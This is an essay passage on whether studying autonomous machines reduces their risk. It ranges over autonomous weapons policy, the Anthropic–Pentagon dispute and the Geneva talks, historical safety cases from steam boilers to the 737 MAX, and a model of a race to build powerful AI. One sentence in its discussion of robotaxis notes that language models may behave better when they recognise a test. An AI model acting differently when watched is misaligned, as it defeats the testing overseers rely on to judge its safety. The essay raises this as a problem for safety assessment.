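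They call the first requirement tracking. The machine's behaviour has to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A hospital robot that drives into visitors in dark coats fails this requirement, because the staff have a good reason for it to stop and its behaviour doesn't respond to that reason.

The other requirement, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the machine understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognises that others may fairly hold them to account. If an engineer knows about the sensor and a nurse knows how visitors dress in winter, but neither knows both, the hospital may fail this test even though together they have all the knowledge needed. Telling each other what they know might be enough to fix this.

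On this account, control doesn't require anyone to approve each action. An engineer who understands the robot and keeps it out of crowded corridors may have more control over it than a nurse who approves every doorway without looking.

The account does not specify how much understanding is enough. If it required tracing every output of a vision network to its causes, no robot with such a network would meet the standard. Good testing and an honest briefing may be enough if understanding means knowing when the robot fails, how often and how badly. This second interpretation seems better because a person would use that knowledge to limit or stop the machine.

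### Could weapons be more lawful than soldiers?

All these arguments apply most strongly to weapons. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The person may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when or where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for building autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Soldiers sometimes break the laws of war because they are frightened, angry or grieving. A machine feels none of this, and it can hold its fire in doubtful cases because it doesn't need to protect itself. With enough research, engineers could give it good sensors and a component that blocks unlawful attacks. If it then obeyed the law better than soldiers do, using it in their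 place would save civilians.

Arkin's conclusion depends, as he accepted, on that research succeeding, so his argument is a clear example of the hope that understanding reduces risk. If the research did succeed, refusing to use the machines would lead to more civilian deaths. But as with the repaired delivery robots, fewer civilian deaths per attack doesn't guarantee fewer in total, because an army with cheap machines may attack more often.

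Enemies make it hard to know how often autonomous weapons will fail, because they study the weapons' weaknesses. UNIDIR lists jamming, hacking, false signals and civilians used as shields among the possible causes of failure. A weapon might also be operating where it may lawfully attack any unidentified vehicle, until an ambulance or a bus full of civilians arrives. By 2016, Google had driven its self-driving test cars more than two million kilometres and still wanted considerably more testing. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons that learn to choose targets.

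Military aims can conflict with safety too. A commander planning a surprise attack may value radio silence above the ability to shut a weapon down. Commanders may also not want their weapons to be too predictable, because the enemy could learn to counter them. An army would ideally like a weapon that only its own side can predict, but such a weapon is difficult to build and difficult for outsiders to check.

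### When soldiers must rely on such weapons

Heather Roff and David Danks asked in "Trust but Verify" (2018) whether soldiers could ever properly trust an autonomous weapon. People trust a rifle because it does the same thing each time. Roff and Danks argued that a truly autonomous weapon won't have that predictability in the changing conditions of war, so soldiers would need the deeper trust they have in comrades, which rests on knowing someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. The way armies bought such systems and trained people to use them gave soldiers no chance to develop that trust.

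Wood and Rebera are more hopeful. They compare a good operator to an animal handler, who can't explain a dog's brain but notices small signs of what the dog is about to do. Operators who work with a machine could similarly learn to tell when it is near the limit of its abilities. But a dog stays much the same from one week to the next, while a software update can change a weapon overnight without changing the signs its operator has learned to read.

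Their paper also offers the rule that, other things being equal, people should not use an opaque system. They imagine security staff whose software wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. If a person must decide what happens next, they can look at the video and see the mistake. In an autonomous weapon, the same mistake could kill the man. Because the software is opaque, its users may not know which mistakes to guard against when they set the weapon's limits.

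Wood and Rebera make an exception to preserve human judgement, which they treat as a resource that tiredness and overload use up. They describe a commander who can manage her present defences but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. If she has no simpler system and no colleague to spare, she may hand some tasks, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an opaque system to save her judgement for the rest. But she ought not to deploy it unless she knows roughly how it works, what mistakes it could make and how severe they might be, because otherwise she can't set sensible limits on it. If her understanding is only basic, she should set tight limits on the time and place of its use.

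This practical rule ties what people are permitted to do to what they know, but it relies heavily on self-assessment. People tend to overrate their understanding of how things work, and a tired commander has to judge how tired she is. Wood and Rebera add that anyone who delegated tasks should end the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. That seems mistaken, because she will need some judgement left if the opaque system does something unexpected late in the day.

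The rule also gets weaker as war gets faster, because if every commander is always close to overload, the exception always applies. Wood and Rebera would answer that superiors should take the decision away from anyone unfit to make it, as they already do with subordinates in distress, but superiors need time to do that too.

### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense issued its rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote them in 2023. The weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, and test the weapon under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Senior officials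 review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The department can waive much of that review when there is an urgent military need, but not the legal part.

These duties are demanding, but people who fulfill them can't learn more than testing shows. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without such an error. Even that result applies only to the countermeasures they thought of.

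People also disagree about which weapons the duties cover. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap that the Pentagon's push for AI has exposed.

Policy has been moving towards more autonomy. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report that NDTV reprinted, the Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and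 that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report, adds that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to build autonomous systems and supply them across the armed forces.

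In February 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, refused to drop a contract term that barred the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, and another on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current leading AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons. He accepted that the weapons might one day be important for defence, and offered to help with research on reliability. The Pentagon answered that it did not want to build weapons that work without human involvement, but that it must be free to use the models for all lawful purposes. It then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

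Amodei's objection was about whether the systems were known to be reliable, so good enough evidence of reliability would remove it. The Pentagon's reply instead addressed whether a supplier or the government decides what is reliable enough. More testing would not settle that question, though it might make the disagreement matter less.

### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

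About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes Brazil's ambassador, who complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

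Some governments had earlier preferred to wait until they knew more. UNIDIR warned in 2016 that waiting could cause the harm it was meant to avoid, since the weapons would develop in the meantime. It suggested, among other options, a ban or moratorium that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a weapon, so that a lack of evidence would keep the weapon out.

### Objections that knowledge cannot answer

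After the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that directly target people. Better engineering could exempt a weapon from the first ban by making it predictable, but the second would apply however predictable the weapon was.

A hypothetical weapon that its engineers understand completely shows which other objections depend on ignorance. The engineers could tell commanders in advance what it would attack in any situation. Sparrow's responsibility gap would close, because a commander who sent the weapon out would know whom it was going to kill. Most of the accidents UNIDIR describes would not happen, and soldiers could trust the weapon as they trust a rifle. Amodei's doubts about reliability would no longer apply.

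Other worries would remain even if autonomous weapons were predictable. The UN human rights office fears that weapons which target people will spread to armed groups and criminals, who would find a reliable weapon at least as useful as an erratic one. A perfectly lawful weapon could also be merciless. Wood and Rebera discuss the "naked soldier", an enemy who is seen bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The law generally allows soldiers to shoot him, but some have been unable to do it. Engineers could program a weapon to spare bathers, but Wood and Rebera doubt that anyone could list every circumstance that might make a person hesitate.

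Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, was among those who argued that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. On this view, it is wrong to kill people unless a human being has considered whether they should die, and an autonomous weapon kills without anyone having done so. Using one therefore treats the people it kills as objects, even if they are lawful targets and the weapon makes no mistakes.

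Artillery is a problem for this argument, since gunners often shell people they have never seen. Its defenders can reply that the gunners chose the place and the moment, while the person who activates an autonomous weapon may know neither. But this reply makes the argument about knowledge again. If the engineers could tell a commander exactly when and where the imaginary weapon would strike, she would know more about its victims than most gunners do about theirs. To object to the weapon even then, defenders have to say that her knowledge isn't enough and that a person must make each decision to kill. Some do say this, and accept that landmines are wrong for the same reason.

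UNIDIR disagrees with those who dismiss the whole objection as mere revulsion, and cites research that treats emotions as an indispensable guide to whether a risk is morally acceptable. Revulsion doesn't prove that a weapon is wrong, since it has been mistaken about many new medical procedures. But test results wouldn't show that it was mistaken about a weapon.

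## What happened as other technologies became better understood

Much of the hope that studying autonomous machines will make them safer comes from experience with older technologies. Airliners crash far less often than they did in the 1950s, and engineers understand them better. But people had good evidence that asbestos was dangerous for decades while builders went on putting it in walls and ceilings. The two histories differ mainly in who had the knowledge and whether anyone could make others act on it.

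### Steam boilers

James Watt's steam engines used low pressure, between 5 and 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt thought it too likely to burst the boiler. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and many of the boilers exploded, especially on steamboats. In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994), the software engineer Nancy Leveson told this story as a warning to programmers. Her paper, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), cites an official American estimate that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

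Engineers of the time knew a lot about how steam drives a piston but little about how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion weakens one. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, partly because the engineers who designed these devices understood boilers poorly. They had also assumed that operators would be careful, but operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

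In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, spent six years experimenting with boilers. The US government helped to pay for the apparatus, its first grant for technological research. The experiments disproved several popular theories of why boilers explode. In its reports, the Institute told builders how to make safer boilers and asked Congress for a law. Congress didn't pass an effective law until 1852. That law reduced accidents on steamboats but didn't cover locomotives or factories, where boilers continued to explode.

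Britain enforced high standards for boilers more widely in the later nineteenth century. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, which had about twice the population. American engineers had access to much the same science, so ignorance can't explain most of that gap. Enforcement probably explains much of it, though the two countries may also have had different numbers of boilers.

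Insurance companies helped by inspecting the boilers they covered and publishing what they found. Marten, the chief engineer of one such company, collected accounts of explosions in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first boiler code, a common set of rules for design and construction, in the 1910s, about a century after a British parliamentary committee recommended frequent inspections in 1817.

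By the end of the twentieth century, accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels killed just under 13 people a year in North America, according to ACHR News. Some of the fall in deaths since 1905 must be due to electric motors, which replaced many steam engines. The main remaining cause of accidents was human error, which better metallurgy doesn't prevent.

Leveson thought software in the 1990s was like the early boiler, because both lagged behind the machines they served and were built on little science. She pointed to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers had replaced the usual hardware safety interlocks with software. It gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the company put hardware safety devices back. She also praised a Canadian nuclear plant for writing its emergency shutdown program in code simple enough for people to verify.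 The program had about 6,000 lines, compared with 100,000 in the equivalent British program.

Her advice was to keep designs simple and retain independent safety devices, which she considered more practical than Watt's campaign against high pressure. The advice is still sound, but knowledge about software may not build up as readily as knowledge about boilers did. An experiment in Philadelphia helped builders everywhere because steel follows the same physical laws in every boiler, whereas a fault found in one program may have no counterpart in the next.

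### The Comet and the fall in fatal accidents

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. Three Comets broke up in the air over the next two years, killing 99 people. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains how the makers, who had tested the aircraft more severely than the rules required, came to believe it was safe.

An airliner's cabin swells slightly each time the crew pressurises it and shrinks again on landing. Over many flights, this can crack the metal, a process engineers call fatigue. De Havilland first showed that a prototype cabin for its Comet airliner could withstand twice its normal pressure. In 1953 it tested the same cabin for fatigue, and the metal failed at a window corner after 16,000 simulated flights. The company planned to use each Comet for 10,000 flights, so the margin looked comfortable.

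But the high pressure in the earlier test had stretched the metal at the prototype's window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had been through that. The aircraft that crashed near Elba in January 1954 had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one that crashed near Naples that April had made 900. De Havilland's extra caution in testing had made the prototype less representative of the Comets in service.

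After the Elba crash, the airline grounded its Comets and de Havilland modified everything it could imagine had gone wrong, but nobody thought of fatigue in the cabin. The Comets returned to service on 23 March 1954, and another crashed near Naples 16 days later. Investigators then put a used Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized and depressurized its cabin. It burst at the corner of a hatch window after a combined total of 3,060 real and simulated flights. Salvage crews used divers and cameras to recover a piece of the Elba aircraft with the same kind of crack.

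From July 1956, British rules required aircraft makers to test for fatigue on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests. Comets didn't carry passengers again until 1958. The later ones had rounded windows, but the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows that cracks started at rivet holes instead in fatigue tests.

Fatal accidents became much rarer over the following decades. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* gives a rate of more than 35 per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. At the 1959 rate, the 33.1 million jet departures in 2025 would have led to more than 1,100 fatal accidents. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

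The improvement has also outpaced the growth in flying. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the last two decades and finds that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% while departures rose by 22%. The number of fatal accidents therefore fell to about 0.4 × 1.22 = 0.49 of what it had been. (Boeing leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 241 people on board, because investigators had not yet settled its cause. Including it would add one accident to 31.)

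### Downer's explanation

Tests before launch cannot show that an airliner's critical systems meet the standard of one failure in a billion hours, yet in service they seem to be about that reliable. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, tries to explain this in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). He argues that officials appear to deduce a new airliner's reliability from tests and models, but in practice they rely on how similar aircraft have performed.

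On his account, three habits made this possible. Manufacturers change their designs very little from one model to the next. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for long hours, which reveals rare faults. Investigators work hard to find the cause of each failure, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years, so that engineers can correct it. These corrections accumulate only because designs change so little. Manufacturers waited until armed forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, although both promised large fuel savings.

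This is the slow removal of faults on which the N/(et) limit is based. The industry kept it up for about seventy years and took care not to add many new faults.

Downer's counterexample is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which broke with the usual design in almost every respect. The 14 that entered service made about 50,000 flights in all, and one crashed in 2000. He concludes that Concorde was much less reliable than ordinary jets. That is probably right, but a single crash is weak evidence. It is compatible with any rate from one crash in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million, a range that includes the average for all jets since 1959, which is about one fatal accident in 1.5 million flights based on Boeing's totals.

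Manufacturers give more credit to innovation. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits the new technology that arrived with each generation of aircraft, as well as gradual improvement. Airbus sells new aircraft, so this view is to be expected, but its account and Downer's are partly about different things. Downer explains why airliners rarely break. Many crashes involved pilots flying fully working aircraft into the ground, and warning devices helped prevent those. A new device on an otherwise familiar aircraft is consistent with both accounts.

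Downer's argument leaves a limited role for prediction. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because a technical belief was false, although engineers had good reasons to hold it. Its main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant.

Boeing had designed the metal skin in small panels with reinforcing straps between them, so that a tear of up to 40 inches would stop at a strap and release the pressure harmlessly. Boeing had also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, without producing a major crack. But that fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, its glue had let salt water in between the metal sheets, and tiny cracks along a row of rivets had joined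 into one too long for the straps to stop.

Downer argues that no amount of diligence can rule out such accidents, because engineers can't tell a false belief from a true one until something fails. These accidents are more likely in highly innovative machines, and they tend to recur until someone finds the cause, as the Comet crashes did. Finding the cause teaches engineers something, so his view supports studying failures more than it supports confidence before they happen. Better tests can still help. Either the Comet or the 737 would have failed sooner on a test with a more representative cabin, though engineers had no particular reason to choose that test.

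### Recombinant DNA

Boilers and airliners turned out to be more dangerous than people had thought, but biologists learned that moving genes between species was less dangerous than they had thought. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumour viruses, might escape and infect people. Nobody had seen this happen or knew how likely it was.

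About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to end the moratorium and match the precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules that set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for some work and forbade a few experiments.

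Researchers then tested how great the danger was. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the usual laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. In another project, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into such bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The institutes began relaxing the rules at the end of the decade, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since Asilomar had endangered public health.

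The research lowered the estimate of the risk without making the bacteria any safer, so it probably prevented almost no harm. But the lower estimate let useful work go ahead with less delay. American regulators approved human insulin from modified bacteria in 1982. Some scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. It was excessive in hindsight, but in 1974 a short pause kept open the option of stopping and delayed little work.

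The reassurance applied to particular strains in particular experiments, and laboratories still use strict containment for dangerous microbes, so the case doesn't show that strange new technologies usually turn out to be harmless. The pause was also unusually easy to arrange because relatively few laboratories could do the work, many depended on the same public funds, and nobody yet had a product to sell.

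### Asbestos

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists fire and is cheap to mine. In 1898, British factory inspectors reported that its dust was harming workers and that the particles looked sharp under a microscope. A government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers it examined. New rules then limited dust in some factories but did not protect the builders and insulation fitters who handled the finished product.

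Evidence of the harm asbestos causes kept growing. In 1955 Richard Doll found that men who had worked for many years in a British asbestos factory had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, an otherwise rare cancer, including in people who had only lived near the mines. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999, 101 years after the inspectors' report. American regulators banned most uses in 1989, but a court overturned most of that ban two years later. Regulators banned white asbestos, the last kind still in use there, in 2024.

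Mesothelioma usually appears several decades after a person breathes in asbestos dust. It killed 153 people in Britain in 1968 and around 2,500 a year in the 2010s, long after Britain had stopped importing most asbestos. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide.

Ignorance accounts for part of this. Nobody could have known about mesothelioma in 1930, and people could reasonably hope that reducing the dust would be enough. But some companies worked to keep the evidence quiet. In 1935 the president of one American manufacturer wrote to another firm that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off they would be. The people breathing in asbestos often had no idea of the danger, even though those selling it knew the most about it. Because the disease took so long to appear, a factory could also look safe throughout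 a manager's career.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. Engineers had found damage to the same kind of ring as early as 1981, after the second shuttle flight.

The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against it because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier flight, and rubber forms a poor seal when it is cold. They couldn't prove their case because, although the worst seal damage had occurred on the coldest flight so far, at 53°F, there had also been damage at 75°F. NASA officials disputed the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it.

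The presidential commission that investigated the accident pointed out that the discussion had concentrated on flights with damage. The pattern is much clearer when flights without damage are included.

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damaged rings |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest flights only about once in 300 times (35 ÷ 10,626). NASA already had the data in its files. The engineers had named temperature before the accident, and for a physical reason, so it was not picked out afterwards by comparing many factors. Such a comparison can turn up a striking pattern by chance, and with 20 unrelated factors there is a 6% chance of finding one this strong.

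In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how NASA had come to accept the damage to the rings. The designers had not expected the rings to erode. When they did, engineers analysed the damage, found a reason to think that the joint would still hold, and recorded the erosion as an acceptable risk. The next flight with slightly more damage then seemed close to normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and she found little sign that people had knowingly gambled with lives or broken rules. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, gave the example of a ring that had burned a third of the way to the point of failure, which officials described as a safety factor of three.

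Downer doubts accounts of this kind because every working machine regularly behaves oddly, and only hindsight shows which oddities were warnings. His caution is fair for many accidents but less convincing here, since the engineers identified the right oddity the night before the accident.

After the Challenger disaster, NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the booster joint that had failed, which then held on all 110 later flights. NASA had more trouble changing its habit of getting used to damage. Pieces of foam had often struck the shuttles during launch without causing a disaster, but in 2003 one made a hole in Columbia's wing, which led to the deaths of all seven crew members.

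### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

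This happened off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had known a lot about the danger of MCAS, the automated flight-control software on its 737 MAX. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated falsely in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. During development, engineers made MCAS about four times as powerful, and some people at the regulator who needed to know about the change did not learn of it. Boeing also got permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 it admitted that two of its employees had deceived the officials who decided what training pilots needed.

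After the first 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told pilots what to do if the nose dropped, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months later. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing changed MCAS, the software that had pushed the nose down, to compare two sensors and act only once each time it was triggered. Boeing lists no other fatal loss of a 737 MAX up to the end of 2025.

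In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer argues that good engineering could have caught the design shortcomings behind these accidents. He also describes a weakness in the system that had made airliners so safe. Regulators examine a new design much more closely than a light modification of an old one, but nobody can define exactly what counts as light, so a maker that wants to save time can present a significant change as a small one. Seventy years of experience with the 737 and its relatives was good evidence about its wings and cabin, but not about MCAS.

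### Perrow's normal accidents

Boeing's engineers could have fixed MCAS before anyone died. But the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents no matter how much their owners learn about them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too fast for people to step in.

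Perrow's model case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Downer's account, moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that supplied the cooling system with cold water. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve failed, while its indicator light wrongly showed that it was working. Each fault was trivial and familiar, but together they were dangerous, and nobody had anticipated the combination.

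Such combinations can cause accidents fairly often even when each one is very unlikely. A plant in which 1,000 small things can go wrong has about 166 million possible sets of three. If each set has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of occurring together and causing an accident, the plant will average about one accident every six years. Engineers can't study 166 million combinations, and the next accident will almost certainly involve a different combination from the last.

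The best-known opposition to Perrow's theory came from Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, that run complex, fast-moving operations with very few serious accidents. They credited practices that people can learn, such as paying constant attention to small failures and letting the most expert person decide, whatever their rank. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that the theory covers few real accidents and gives little help in preventing them. Perrow himself did not count Challenger or the Chernobyl nuclear accident as normal accidents.

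Airliners are a difficult case for Perrow. He put large aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, but their fatal accident rate has fallen by a large factor since he wrote. His defenders can reply that he claimed only that accidents were inevitable, and airliners do still crash. But that claim is compatible with almost any accident rate, and passengers' risk depends on the rate.

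The arithmetic also supports Perrow's critics. If engineers make each small fault half as common, and the faults are independent, any three will coincide one-eighth as often, and the plant's accident rate will fall to one in 48 years. Studying a system can therefore reduce even the accidents that nobody foresees. Perrow's argument is stronger where a single accident would be intolerable, because one in 48 years may still be too many, and the only sure way to prevent it is not to build the system.

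### The cases together

| Case | What people learned | From early evidence to effective action | What happened to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Why boilers burst and how to build stronger ones | 35 years for American steamboats, about a century for a common code | Fell from 383 American deaths in 1905 to under 13 a year in North America |
| Comet | Cabins crack much sooner than the tests suggested | 3 years | 99 deaths, then a long fall in accidents across the industry |
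| Recombinant DNA | Common experiments were safer than people feared | About 5 years to relaxed rules | None known before or after |
| Asbestos | The dust causes fatal lung disease and cancer | 101 years in Britain | Still more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide |
| Challenger | Hot gas damages the seals, especially in the cold | 7 years | 7 deaths, then no further failure of the joint |
| 737 MAX | One failed sensor can push the nose down | 8 years from the simulator test | 346 deaths, then no further fatal loss up to 2025 |

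These cases were chosen to illustrate different outcomes, and they are famous because they ended in disaster or striking success, so counting the rows won't show how often knowledge reduces harm. People rarely write books about faults that engineers quietly corrected before anyone was hurt. Dangers that nobody has discovered yet are also missing, as asbestos would have been from a similar list made in 1890. The dates are partly a matter of choice too, since the first warning about asbestos is easier to recognise now than it was in 1898.

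The cases are more useful for showing how people learn to make a technology safer. Boilers and airliners improved most. Their designs changed slowly, nobody could overlook their failures, investigators shared their findings, and someone eventually had the power to stop unsafe machines. Those conditions only partly hold for autonomous systems whose software changes every month.

**Stable design.** According to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), airliners in the early 1990s took four to five years to develop, from the decision to build to official approval. Designers studied how earlier models had failed in service. A robotaxi company that replaced its software every month would have much less time to learn about each version. At Waymo's present mileage, a month might be long enough to notice a jump in injuries, but not in deaths.

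Robotaxi companies can build up a useful record because they run nearly identical cars for thousands of hours a day. Downer found that nuclear reactors are too few and too varied for this. More of that record would still apply after companies revised the cars if they left the parts most important to safety unchanged, such as a simple monitor that can always apply the brakes. As the 737 MAX showed, they would also need to check that revisions described as minor really are.

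People notice a burst boiler or a crashed car at once, but they may not notice a driverless taxi illegally passing a school bus. A software agent can also leave an error in a program that surfaces months later. This kind of harm is more like the harm from asbestos, which built up unnoticed while production grew. Testing may also miss faults in language models that behave better when they recognise a test, a problem that did not arise with boilers.

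An international treaty obliges countries to investigate aviation accidents and publish the results, but compliance is patchy. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 as the treaty requires, and only 19% in Africa. American investigators published a thorough account of the Uber crash in Tempe, which every developer could learn from. Tesla's crash reports are redacted, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong. That is closer to what the asbestos companies did, though the likely harm is far smaller.

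Software can be easier to withdraw or repair than any earlier technology. A company can park a whole fleet of robotaxis within minutes and send all of them a repair overnight, while asbestos stays in walls for decades after a ban. Openly released AI models are the exception, since their developers can't take them back. But people may be unwilling to stop a machine even when they can. Officials let the Comet fly again before they knew why it had crashed, and the 737 MAX kept flying despite an estimate of 15 more crashes. By the time the Comet carried passengers again, rival manufacturers had moved into its market, and a company that expects the same loss will argue to keep operating.

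## How knowledge can add to the danger

A company that fears losing its market to rivals has a reason to skimp on safety, and learning more about those rivals can strengthen that reason. Good's theorem on the value of free evidence does not rule this out, because it assumes that no rival reacts.

Accurate knowledge can also add to the danger when developers use a safety improvement to build a more powerful system, or when attackers learn how to make a machine fail. Philosophers use the term "information hazard" for harm caused by the spread of true information.

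### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

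A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The teams don't care who wins if e = 0, while at e = 1 each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anybody's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/m. Winning in a rival's place is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/m. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n. In equilibrium no team can gain by changing its choice alone, so the two amounts are equal:

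se/m = 1/n, which gives s = m/(en),

or complete safety if m/(en) is more than 1. For two teams with e = 1 and m = 1.5, s is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 0.25.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. For the same two teams, this is c/2. Weaker teams take more risk because they are less likely to win otherwise. The more capable team still wins. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 0.50.

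If every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When e = 1, the second team loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, so the leader's safety can be no higher than its lead. The lead averages 0.5, but any lead beyond 1 adds no safety because a team at 1 is already completely safe. Average safety is about 0.48, so the risk is about 0.52.

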